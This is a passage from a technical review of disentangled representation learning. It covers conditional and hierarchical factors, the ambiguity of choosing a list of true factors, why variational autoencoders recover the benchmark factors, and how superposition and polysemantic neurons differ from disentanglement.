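|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |

The plain code has the larger mutual information gap when the coins are independent, but the XOR code has the larger gap once the coins agree more than about 83% of the time. The plain code always gets a perfect sufficiency score, and the XOR code gets a nearly perfect one when the coins agree 99% of the time, because y1 is then an excellent guess for y2. In this example, minimality stays at 1 for the plain code and 0.5 for the XOR code.

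Almudévar and Ortega want a mixed code's score to rise as the factors become more dependent, because most of what a dimension contains can then be attributed to the right factor. This makes sense for a score that describes information in a particular dataset, but a high score can hide that an encoder will fail when the correlation changes. If the coins agree 99% of the time, a code that stores y1 twice would get a minimality of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.96, but it would reveal nothing about y2 if the coins became independent.

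Zhang and Sugiyama's own definitions of modularity and explicitness avoid this because they contain no probabilities. The plain code is modular because changing y1 never changes the dimension for y2, however often the coins agree. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, similarly identify the factors themselves by how they act on observations. In the strictest version, different factors must affect different pixels. This holds for the positions of two objects that never overlap, but not for the colour and position of a single object. A looser version allows the sets of pixels to overlap, provided neither contains the other. Matthes and colleagues prove that such conditions, together with some technical assumptions, can identify continuous factors even if they are statistically dependent.

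The proofs require that each factor can vary at least a little on its own from any starting point. Two coins that always agree don't meet this requirement. Their faces, y1 and y2, are always equal, so no observation can distinguish them, and they are effectively one factor. The codes (y1, y2) and (y1, y1) are therefore identical on all the data, and minimality and sufficiency are 1 for both.

Almudévar and Ortega's experiment with constructed codes reaches this extreme at the strongest setting of dependence, where their formula makes all four factors identical. Mixing identical factors changes nothing, so every code gets the same scores. The encoders may still differ on an image in which the two coins show different faces, but to find out, someone would have to know that there are two coins and produce such an image.

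## What if some factors exist only when others take certain values?

Correlation makes some combinations of factors rare, but other combinations do not exist. Qiu gives the example of tail length, which varies among mammals that have tails but is undefined for those that don't.

Suppose animals come in two colours, some have tails, and tails come in four lengths. Only animals with tails have a tail length, so there are ten possible animals, two without a tail and eight with one. There would be 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 if colour, presence of a tail and tail length could combine freely. The ten animals form a union of two spaces, one in which only colour varies and one in which colour and length vary. Each space is a product of its own factors, but the union is not a product with separate factors for presence and length.

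There are two ways to restore a product, and each has a drawback. The first is to merge presence and length into one factor with five values, including "none". This gives 2 × 5 = 10 animals, but presence and length are no longer separate. The second is to suppose that every animal has a length setting, which has no visible effect without a tail. This gives 16 states, but the four states for a tailless animal of a given colour look the same. No encoder can recover the length setting from an image of a tailless animal, so no code can be fully explicit.

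### What should an unused dimension contain?

Most encoders output the same number of latent dimensions for every input, so a dimension for tail length must take some value even when there is no tail. Suppose z1 records whether there is a tail and z2 records its length, from 1 to 4. The table leaves out colour.

| Value of z2 without a tail | Entropy of z2 | Total correlation of the code |
|---|---|---|
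| 0 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 1, as for the shortest tail | 1.55 bits | 0.55 bits |
| A random length | 2 bits | 0 |

Setting the tail length z2 to 0 for a tailless animal, which seems the natural choice, makes z2 depend on whether there is a tail. Setting it to a random length makes the dimensions independent but gives the same tailless animal a different code each time. A network trained to make its dimensions independent could also use a dimension for another factor when the first is absent. For example, it could use one dimension for both the phase of a moon and the sharpness of a star, because no object has both.

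Other definitions also assume that factors combine freely. Modularity concerns what happens when one factor changes and the others stay fixed, but removing a tail also removes its length. The proof that a modular and explicit code has a separate decoder for each factor assumes that the same length can occur with and without a tail. The code with 0 does not satisfy factorised support, because only five of the ten combinations of z1 and z2 occur. Setting a tailless animal's tail length to 3 makes no sense as an intervention unless it also adds a tail.

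Almudévar and Ortega's minimality and sufficiency still work if "none" counts as a length, and the code with 0 scores 1 on both. But z2 alone would also score 1 on both, since it determines whether there is a tail.

A direct product of symmetry groups cannot separate presence from length either. Suppose tails have lengths 1 to 4. Let s increase a tail's length by one step, wrapping from 4 to 1, and leave tailless animals unchanged. Let t give a tailless animal a tail of length 2. If s and t belonged to different subgroups of a direct product, their order would not matter. But for a tailless animal, s followed by t gives a length of 2, while t followed by s gives 3. Colour can still have its own subgroup, but presence and length have to share one, as do an object's rotations about three axes, whose order also matters.

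Moons and stars are an easier case. If there are as many phases as degrees of sharpness, a transformation can swap each moon with the star that has the same number on its scale. This swap commutes with steps along the scale, so a direct product can act. But the matching of phases to degrees of sharpness is arbitrary.

### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

Researchers use "hierarchical" for several structures, of which only conditional factors cause these problems.

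| Structure | Example | Can all combinations occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of abstraction | Gender and eyeshadow in photographs of faces | yes |
| Conditional factors | Shape and, for moons only, phase | no |
| Sub-factors | Position, which consists of x and y | yes |

Wang and colleagues describe gender as more abstract than eyeshadow but independent of it. A flat code can give each its own dimension, and the earlier definitions apply unchanged. Sub-factors require a code with blocks of dimensions, which the symmetry definition already allows. The choice of how finely to divide a factor is partly up to the researcher. Wang and colleagues note that size may be one factor in simple images but split into width and height in more complex scenes.

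### A tree of dimensions

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, let which dimensions are in use depend on the input. Their example is medical data, where some differences between patients may exist only among people with diabetes, or only within one subtype of the disease.

Ross and Doshi-Velez organize the representation as a tree. Each node contains a group of continuous dimensions and possibly one categorical variable, whose values can lead to further groups. An input follows one path down the tree, and only the dimensions on that path are active. They compare this to a form in which choosing an option makes more sliders appear.

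They built two kinds of artificial data with known trees. One, Spaceshapes, consists of black-and-white images of a moon, a star or a ship at various positions. A moon also has a phase, a star has a sharpness and a ship has an angle. Some ships have a jet, and only a jet has a length. An image therefore has four continuous factors if it shows a ship with a jet, and three otherwise.

Each example in Chopsticks is a series of 64 numbers that form a line. Depending on the version, the lines vary only in slope, only in height, in both, or in either one. A random choice determines whether a line is cut in the middle. If it is, the right half gets an additional slope, height, or both, and in deeper versions it may be cut again. When both slope and height vary, an uncut line has two continuous factors and a line with two cuts has six.

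Learning such a representation takes two steps. The first algorithm, MIMOSA, compresses the data with an ordinary autoencoder and counts the directions in which the compressed points vary locally. It joins neighbouring points with similar directions into surfaces, then builds the tree by placing higher-dimensional surfaces below the lower-dimensional ones they enclose. The second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder that follows this tree and sets inactive dimensions to 0.

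### Independence among active dimensions

COFHAE also penalises total correlation, but only among active dimensions. Suppose half the images show moons, which vary in phase, and half show stars, which vary in sharpness. If phase and sharpness have separate dimensions, and each is 0 when the other is active, then either dimension reveals the shape, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information. An ordinary total correlation penalty would discourage this code even though the code separates the factors.

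The penalty adapts Kim and Mnih's comparison of real and shuffled codes. Shuffling both dimensions across all images would give a quarter of the codes both a phase and a sharpness, and another quarter neither. COFHAE instead shuffles each dimension only among the images for which it is active, so phases move between moons and sharpness values between stars. If a is the set of active dimensions, the quantity to reduce is

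Σ p(a) KL(q(z | a) ‖ ∏ q(zj | zj is active))

where the sum runs over the possible sets a, and the product over the dimensions in a. It is 0 for the separate phase and sharpness dimensions.

Ross and Doshi-Velez call it a major assumption that continuous factors are independent once the categories are known. For factors shared across categories, the penalty relies on a slightly stronger assumption, that they are also independent of the category. If ships appeared mostly on the left, for example, the penalty would penalise an accurate position dimension, because shuffling mixes the positions of all shapes.

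An experiment on one version of Chopsticks tested the parts of the method. Giving an autoencoder the true tree and each example's path improved its score. Adding the ordinary penalty did not appear to help, but adding the conditional penalty brought the score close to that of a network trained on the true factor values. The conditional penalty did not bring the score that close without the paths.

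### A score for conditional factors

To compare a factor y with a latent dimension z, Ross and Doshi-Velez train one model to predict z from y and another to predict y from z. They combine the shares of variance explained, counting negative values as 0:

R²(y ↔ z) = √(R²(y → z) × R²(z → y))

The score depends on how well a factor and a dimension predict each other. If y ranges evenly from −1 to 1 and z = y², then y predicts z perfectly, but z gives no information about the sign of y, so the score is 0. A measure called R⁴ takes the score of the best dimension for each factor and averages these scores over the factors.

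R⁴ can give a dimension credit for being inactive when a factor is inactive. Suppose tail length counts as 0 for tailless animals, and a dimension z is also 0 for them but a random length from 1 to 4 for the others. Then z gets 0.71 for tail length, although it contains no information about how long any tail is. A conditional version of R⁴ avoids this by comparing a factor and a dimension only where both are active.

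The conditional version of R⁴ also allows different dimensions to represent the same factor in different parts of the data, provided they are never active together. In the best COFHAE run on Spaceshapes, each shape had its own pair of dimensions for position, and the run scored 0.79 on the ordinary R⁴ and 0.89 on the conditional version. A β-TCVAE that used one dimension for both the phase of moons and the sharpness of stars scored 0.47 on the ordinary R⁴ and 0.69 on the conditional version.

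Ross and Doshi-Velez consider such arrangements nearly equivalent for a user and leave open which is most natural. But the choice matters for some purposes. With three pairs of dimensions for position, a system must identify an object's shape before it can move the object to the left. The code with three pairs is also not compact, and the β-TCVAE's shared dimension is not modular if phase and sharpness count as different factors.

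### Results and unsolved cases

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested MIMOSA on Spaceshapes and eight versions of Chopsticks. It found the correct tree for all but the version of Chopsticks with up to two cuts in which either slope or height varied. On that version, it generally recovered 12 of the 14 nodes and discarded a quarter of the training examples as outliers.

COFHAE had the highest conditional scores on all nine datasets and was nearly perfect on six. The comparison included six flat methods, two of which were given the true structure of the discrete variables. Some flat methods were sometimes competitive, but stronger disentanglement penalties often lowered their scores. Spaceshapes is a relatively mild test because a flat code could separate every factor except jet length.

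The method had difficulty with the most complex trees, and several other problems remained:

- Noise can make a surface with one dimension look as if it had two or three, and MIMOSA then misclassifies it.
- If a group contains several continuous dimensions, different mixtures of them can be equally independent. Scores tended to fall when the factors were Gaussian.
- The representation must be a tree, so an input cannot follow several paths at once.
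- All the data were artificial, although the motivating example was medical.

### Independent groups and layered generators

Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, weaken independence by dividing the code into groups. Total correlation splits into the dependence between groups and the dependence within each group:

TC(z) = TC(between groups) + Σ TC(within each group)

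Their objective gives the two terms separate weights. In the circle code, with one number for column and two for colour, the total correlation of 1.5 bits lies entirely within the colour group, so a penalty between groups would not affect it. Separate weights suit sub-factors but do not solve the tail problem. If presence and length are in different groups, the penalty between groups still includes their 1 bit of dependence. If they are in the same group, a low weight can keep the penalty for that dependence small, but the length dimension still needs a value when there is no tail.

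Esmaeili and colleagues consider a code successful if the dependence between its dimensions matches the structure the researcher chose, the dimensions are interpretable, and the code works for unseen combinations. On newsgroup messages, they used two groups of 25 topics and allowed dependence between the groups but not within them. The network learned correlated topics such as religion and Middle Eastern politics. On images of simple shapes with independent factors, it scored 0.39 on Eastwood and Williams's measure, compared with 0.41 for a β-VAE, so the grouping gave no clear advantage there.

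Layered generative models mostly address levels of abstraction. *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* (2017) reports that a variational autoencoder with three stacked layers of latent variables did not learn a meaningful hierarchy on two sets of digit images. It proposes independent latent variables that enter the network at different depths. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* trains the deepest, most abstract level first and then adds the others. It measures success with the mutual information gap and other scores that ignore hierarchy. Its networks clearly outperformed the β-VAE on the mutual information gap, but each reported result averages only the best three of three to five runs.

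*FineGAN* (Singh, Ojha and Lee, 2018) makes one code depend on another. The network draws a background, then an object's outline from a "parent" code, and then its colours and texture from a "child" code. For images of birds, it used 20 parent codes and 200 child codes, with each child assigned to one parent during training. The child therefore determines the parent, and the two codes share log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. FineGAN uses this dependence to make the parent code represent what several kinds of bird have in common, whereas an independence penalty would discourage it.

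The dependence is between the factors' values, and both factors are always present. After training, one can combine a parent code with another parent's child code to change a bird's shape but keep its colours. Singh and colleagues judge success by how realistic the images are and how well the codes sort real photographs into species. The codes sorted birds with 12.6% accuracy, compared with 6.1% for the best earlier method, but methods trained with labels were far more accurate. The child codes grouped photographs of cars by colour instead of model.

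### Factors that exist only locally

Qiu defines a factor as a smooth flow on the set of possible data points, which handles tail length without a default value. A factor describes a data point only if varying the factor changes that point, so tail length is a factor only near data points that show an animal with a tail. Disentangling the data means finding suitable coordinates for each small region. The definition does not require the coordinates for position to match between images of ships and images of stars. The presence of a tail does not count as a factor, because adding a tail is a jump rather than a gradual change.

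The local definition and the tree can give different factors for the same data. In the version of Chopsticks with only slopes and at most one cut, an uncut line is identical to a cut line whose right half has an additional slope of 0. Every uncut line is therefore close to cut lines with a small additional slope, so by Qiu's definition the additional slope is a factor for uncut lines too. Ross and Doshi-Velez treat it as inactive for uncut lines, because half of the examples have an additional slope of exactly 0. How the data are distributed doesn't affect Qiu's definition, which depends only on which data points are possible.

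### When can data reveal a hierarchy?

Recent theory mainly concerns hierarchies of causes, in which upper latent variables influence lower ones. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) explains why data cannot reveal such a hierarchy without further assumptions. If an upper variable has no direct effect on the observations, removing it while keeping the joint distribution of the variables below it leaves the likelihood unchanged. In the earlier example of the two 3D printers, a table with the probability of each combination of shape and colour predicts the objects as well as a model that includes the printers.

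Stronger assumptions can make a hierarchy recoverable. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a 2023 result for nonlinear hierarchies in which each latent variable has at least two children with no other parent, and no sibling influences another, even indirectly. Under some technical conditions, the data then determine the structure and each variable up to an invertible change of scale. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) instead uses observations over time. With L layers of latent variables, 2L + 1 adjacent observations (seven for three layers) can identify the layers together as one block. Assumptions about sparse connections then make it possible to separate the layers and the variables within them. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) aims to locate the latent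 variables and find the causal relations among them, rather than to produce a disentangled code.

In such hierarchies, a lower variable normally has a value in every observation, so the results do not settle when data can reveal that a factor is absent. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest looking for the shortest description of the data. Suppose seven-eighths of the examples need one number and the rest need eight, with 32 bits per number. A flat code needs 8 × 32 = 256 bits for every example. A tree needs one bit to choose between the two kinds, and on average

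1 + ⅞ × 32 + ⅛ × 256 = 61 bits

This gives a reason to prefer the tree but does not prove that the tree is the only solution. Even if it is, the eight numbers could still mix the factors, because mixing them doesn't necessarily make the description longer.

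## Who decides which factors are the true ones?

All the definitions so far, except statistical independence, compare a code with a list of factors, transformations or interventions that someone has supplied. Even when a graphics program draws the images from known numbers, the images don't determine this list, because another program could draw the same images from different numbers. A code can therefore be disentangled for one program and entangled for the other.

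### Two lists for one position

Suppose an object's coordinates x and y, measured from the centre of the image, are independent standard Gaussians. Its distance r from the centre and its angle θ describe the same position, with x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ. For example, an object at (0.6, 0.8) has a distance of 1 and an angle of 53°. Moving it 0.6 to the right leaves y unchanged but changes both the distance, to 1.44, and the angle, to 34°.

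The joint density of x and y is

p(x, y) = (1/2π) exp(−(x² + y²)/2)

To get the density of r and θ, one multiplies by r, because a small patch of width dr and angle dθ has an area of r dr dθ. Since x² + y² = r², this gives

p(r, θ) = r × (1/2π) exp(−r²/2) = [r exp(−r²/2)] × [1/(2π)]

The left bracket depends only on r, and the right bracket is the constant density of an angle between 0 and 2π, so distance and angle are also independent. Both lists have a total correlation of 0, so we cannot use independence to decide which one contains the true factors.

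The earlier mixtures of brightness and size had the same property, but few people would call "bright and large" a factor. Both lists here are in common use. Maps give positions as north and east, and radar screens give distance and direction.

Other distributions can break the tie, but the true factors would then depend on the shape of the room. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere in a square room, x and y are independent but distance and angle are not, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners. In a round room, distance and angle are independent but x and y are not.

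Colour has the same ambiguity. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, while many drawing programs offer hue, saturation and brightness. In one common version, brightness is the level of the strongest light, and saturation is 1 minus the ratio of the weakest to the strongest. Hue is an angle on a colour circle that starts at red. A brown made of 80% red, 40% green and 20% blue has a brightness of 80%, a saturation of 75% and a hue of 20°. Halving its brightness halves all three lights. Removing the blue light instead raises the saturation to 100% and changes the hue to 30°.

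If the three lights are independent and every intensity is equally likely, then hue, saturation and brightness are also independent. Given the intensity of the strongest light, which sets the brightness, the other two are uniform between 0 and that value, so their ratios to it do not depend on brightness. Neither do saturation and hue, which those ratios determine. Given the weakest intensity as well, the middle one is uniform between the other two. Its relative position and the order of the lights determine the hue, so hue does not depend on saturation either.

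### Two ways to split the same moves

Symmetries do not settle the matter. On a wrapped grid with N columns and N rows, every move consists of a steps to the right and b steps up. The usual split separates "right" from "up", but, as with Zhang and Sugiyama's shifts of a plane, "right" and "right and up together" work equally well:

(a, b) = (a − b)·(1, 0) + b·(1, 1)

All numbers wrap around at N. Each move has exactly one such description, and the order of the steps does not matter, so this is also a direct product. The table shows what happens to the code (x − y, y) when N is 8 and the object starts in column 5, row 2.

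| Move | Position (x, y) | Code (x − y, y) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Right | (6, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Right and up together | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Up | (5, 3) | (2, 3) |

The code (x − y, y) is disentangled if the moves are split into "right" and "right and up together", because "right" changes only the first number and "right and up together" changes only the second. Under the usual split into "right" and "up", it is entangled, because "up" changes both numbers. The plain code (x, y) is disentangled under the usual split and entangled under the other. The moves on this grid can be split into two cycles of eight in 48 ways. Also requiring the factors to be independent doesn't settle which split to use, because x − y and y are independent if all positions are equally likely. With eight hues, the same construction can mix position with colour, as in the code (column − hue, hue).

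A group may also split more finely. Higgins and colleagues write that a cycle of N steps can split whenever N is not prime, and give N = 4 as an example, but a cycle of four cannot be split. It would have to split into two cycles of two, and in a product of two such cycles, making any move twice leads back to the start. In a cycle of four, making a single step twice leads to the opposite position.

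A cycle of six does split, into cycles of two and three.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In a cycle of six positions, each position has its own pair of remainders after dividing by 2 and by 3. A move of three positions changes only the first remainder, and a move of four changes only the second. The pair is therefore a disentangled code for the split into these two kinds of move, although a single step to the right changes both remainders. In general, a cycle of N positions splits this way if N is the product of two numbers greater than 1 with no common divisor except 1, which is true of 6, 10 and 12 but not of 4, 8 and 9.

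Higgins and colleagues are more concerned about unnatural splits that mix position with colour than about finer splits. They consider finer splits harmless because the parts needed for a later task can still be picked out. But widening the grid from eight columns to ten would make a new pair of factors available, although nothing about the object has changed.

### Four answers

Higgins and colleagues argue that the structure of the world makes a split natural, and that an agent can discover this structure by acting, for example by using gravity to separate vertical from horizontal movement. This is a good argument because the world contains differences that the abstract group of shifts leaves out. All directions are equivalent in the group, but lifting a box takes more force than sliding it, and an agent can learn this by trying both.

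But all directions along the floor are equivalent with respect to gravity, so gravity gives no reason to describe positions there by x and y rather than by distance and angle. The factors an agent discovers also depend on the actions it can take. An agent with one button for "right" and another for "right and up" would find that each button changes only one part of the code (x − y, y), so it would have no reason to prefer (x, y).

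One can accept this dependence and let the available interventions define the factors. For example, a gantry crane runs on straight rails, so its operator can change x without changing y. A tower crane swings around a mast and moves its hook along an arm, so its operator can change angle and distance separately. Even if the two cranes' loads have the same distribution of positions, each crane has its own definite list of factors, which anyone can check by using the controls. This list stays the same when the operator starts to favour one corner of the site, although the factors may no longer be independent.

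One drawback is that two identical sets of photographs can have different true factors, depending on equipment that the photographs do not show. Many factors, such as the age of a person in a portrait, have no controls at all. It is also still unclear whether turning a knob counts as one intervention or two. The usual scores do not help to justify a list of factors either. Carbonneau and colleagues classify several of them as intervention-based, but these scores select labelled examples in which one factor, or every factor but one, has a fixed value, and whoever wrote the labels had already chosen the factors.

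Carbonneau and colleagues themselves call the choice of factors "application-specific". A task can determine which variables are factors and which are nuisances, and how finely to divide a factor, when the data do not. Higgins and colleagues remark that one need not represent each tree to find a forest, so a task of this kind may need only position as a whole. Success at a task can also be measured even when nobody agrees on the factors.

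However, Bengio, Courville and Vincent wanted disentangled codes because the later tasks are often unknown. Different tasks can also require different lists of factors. Whether an object is in the upper half of the image depends only on its vertical coordinate y, and whether it is within a robot's reach may depend only on its distance r from the origin. A system built for these two tasks could use the code (y, r), whose dimensions are dependent and do not reveal whether the object is on the left or the right. A task that needs the full position may work equally well with Cartesian or polar coordinates.

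The remaining candidate is human judgement. In 2018, Higgins and colleagues observed that most work on disentangling still relied on comparison with human intuition. This is the right standard if the purpose is to let people read and edit a code. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives the example of a code for faces whose dimensions are the direction of the face, skin brightness and hair length. Rotating the code loses no information, but one dimension might then be 0.75 × direction + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length, which would not be a useful control for someone editing a face.

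People's intuitions differ, though. A painter may think in hues and a display engineer in red, green and blue. People may also list an object's rotations about three axes as three factors, which no code can separate under the symmetry definition. And if a code is supposed to reveal something new about the data, a factor that nobody has named yet would fail a test based on intuition.

On the standard benchmarks, the four answers mostly agree. The designer wrote the program that generates the data, so its parameters are both the structure of the simulated world and what researchers can intervene on. The designer also chose parameters with familiar names, and researchers then score codes by how well they separate those parameters.

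### Why networks found the designers' factors

Variational autoencoders often score well on these benchmarks without labels, although Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed in general. Rolínek and colleagues traced this success to the independent noise that the encoder adds to each latent dimension, which gives some rotations of the code a lower training loss than others.

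Suppose that raising an object's brightness by 1 changes the image by 4 units of pixel distance, while raising its size by 1 changes it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. Let v1 and v2 be the noise variances of the two latent dimensions. The penalty in the training objective rises as the noise falls. For a fixed penalty, the product v1·v2 is approximately fixed, say at 0.0001, but training can still change how the noise is divided between the two dimensions.

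| Code | Squared error caused by noise | Best v1 and v2 | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and size on separate axes | 16·v1 + v2 | 0.0025 and 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Rotated by 45° | 8.5·v1 + 8.5·v2 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.17 |

With separate axes, the network can encode brightness precisely, where an error would be visible, and encode size less precisely. In the rotated code, both dimensions affect brightness, so both need to be fairly precise. If the two factors changed the image equally, by 4 units each, the lowest error would be 0.32 for every rotation, so training would not favor separate axes.

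Rolínek and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a simplified objective. The noise pushes the decoder towards a state in which small changes in different latent dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions. This resembles principal component analysis, a classical method that describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, pointed out that perpendicular directions need not be the principal ones, and proved that the two align in linear networks. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) also found, in a linear experiment, that the β-VAE learned the principal components regardless of the value of β.

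To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could correlate its noise across dimensions. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, it scored an average of 0.12 on a version of the mutual information gap. The ordinary β-VAE scored 0.33 and a plain autoencoder 0.09, so allowing correlated noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage over the plain autoencoder.

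### Small changes to the images

If this explanation is right, the networks find the designers' factors only when these factors match the main directions of variation in the pixels. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering the images and keeping the factors. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained β-VAEs repeatedly on the original images and kept the networks with the highest and lowest mutual information gaps.
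2. They trained another network to make a small change to each image, based on its factor values. The changes made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones.
3. They trained several kinds of network from scratch on the altered images.

No pixel changed by more than 0.175 in Shapes3D or 0.1 in dSprites. The control images were the originals with random noise of the same maximum size added. The table shows the mutual information gap on Shapes3D, averaged over ten runs.

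| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The first four methods are variational autoencoders, and all of them did much worse on the altered images. The β-VAE lost almost all of its advantage over a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.06 on the original images. PCL, which is not a variational autoencoder, did about as well as before. The factors could therefore still be recovered from the altered images, at least by a method that uses the order of images in a sequence. SlowVAE also uses this order, but its score fell.

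The evidence from dSprites is weaker. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on the altered images, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14. FactorVAE's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 on the altered images and even further, to 0.16, with noise. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ little from each other, so noise can hide the less prominent factors. When they retuned the methods on Shapes3D, much stronger penalties restored some of the scores, but only once the networks had begun to leave needed dimensions unused.

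The altered images still come from the same parameters in the same combinations, so if the program defines the factors, they have not changed. But someone who defines the true factors as the main directions of variation could argue that the alteration changed them.

The entangled networks are also less chaotic than their scores suggest. Zietlow and colleagues examined four networks trained on the original Shapes3D images. In a plane of two latent dimensions, all four encoded wall colour as an angle and orientation as the distance from the centre. Each factor therefore has its own polar coordinate, but the mutual information gap is calculated only along the original axes.

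Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring distances between images. In the usual benchmarks, images with similar factor values tend to have similar pixels, and trained β-VAEs reproduce these distances in their codes. Michlo and colleagues argue that this match is an accident of how people designed the data. Their counterexample is a chess piece that always stands in the middle of a square. Any two positions differ by the same number of pixels, so the pixel distances give no ordering of the positions, as in Quessard and colleagues' test with the ball.

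Variational autoencoders failed to learn disentangled codes on a dataset with this property. Michlo and colleagues then changed the reconstruction loss, which defines how different two images are, and the networks could capture the factors. The images and factors stayed the same, so the improvement came from the researchers' choice of loss. Michlo and colleagues therefore call the benchmark factors "subjective".

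### Do natural images favour any list?

Zietlow and colleagues left open whether real data contain the kind of structure that helped on the benchmarks. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that variational autoencoders succeed when the factors are well separated, as in most artificial data, and fail on more complex data, such as data with dependent factors. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) found that variational autoencoders consistently struggled to capture directions with little variation, even in simple three-dimensional Gaussian data.

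Colour is a more favourable case because its structure in natural images is well known. Removing the correlations between the eye's responses to red, green and blue light gives one axis for brightness and two "opponent" axes, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. These axes are a third list of factors. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, looked for them in autoencoders trained on natural images. These networks encode an image as a set of channels, each with one number for every region of the image. When a network had only three channels, one controlled brightness and the other two closely followed the opponent axes.

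This agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' explanation for variational autoencoders. But the same alignment appeared in a plain autoencoder, which adds no noise and, according to that explanation, should be no more likely to learn one rotation than another. Something else about the images or the networks must also contribute.

The alignment was only partial in larger networks. Santamaria and colleagues examined five image generators' variational autoencoders, which had 4 to 32 channels. A single channel usually shifted a mixture of colours, and several channels could shift an image towards the same colour. The three axes were still present, but the researchers had to recover them by applying principal component analysis to the channels' effects on colour. Large shifts along a channel also changed edges and textures, so colour was not fully separate from the rest of the image.

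Santamaria and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Pach and co-authors, who tested one of the same autoencoders on uniformly coloured images and described its colour code in terms of hue, saturation and lightness. The two descriptions need not conflict, because in a plane with a red–green axis and a blue–yellow axis, the angle corresponds roughly to hue and the distance from the centre to saturation.

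## How does monosemanticity differ from disentanglement?

A channel that shifts several colours at once is a mild case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron or learned feature responds to several concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, find this problem in many networks. One neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron or feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept.

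Monosemanticity sounds like modularity, and some authors treat the two goals as one. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, define disentanglement as the conversion of polysemantic signals into monosemantic components. But the two terms involve different assumptions about the number of factors, and a neuron can meet one requirement and fail the other.

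### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained many polysemantic neurons by superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If features with directions d1, d2 and so on have values x1, x2 and so on, the layer's activation vector is x1·d1 + x2·d2 + …

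A layer with n dimensions can have only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, a feature for Martin Luther King is sparse because most words in a text do not refer to him.

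To show that training can produce superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a network that compresses five features into two numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

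Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart and non-neighbouring ones are 144° apart. The overlap (dot product) of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others.

| Feature | First dimension | Second dimension | Overlap with feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 |
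| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 |

The first dimension depends on all five features and the second on four. No two-dimensional code could represent all five and be modular, because a modular code has at most one factor per dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the same pigeonhole argument for any layer with more features than neurons. Using directions instead of axes, as the symmetry definition allows, doesn't help, because a plane splits into at most two lines.

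A calculation shows why the network needs the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into a term for features that the code leaves out and a term for interference, which is the sum of the squared overlaps. In the table, all features are equally important and there is no bias b. The ReLU column covers inputs with one feature active at full strength.

| Code | Cost of missing features | Interference without ReLU | Interference with ReLU |
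|---|---|---|---|
| Two features on separate axes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 0 | 7.5 | 0.95 |

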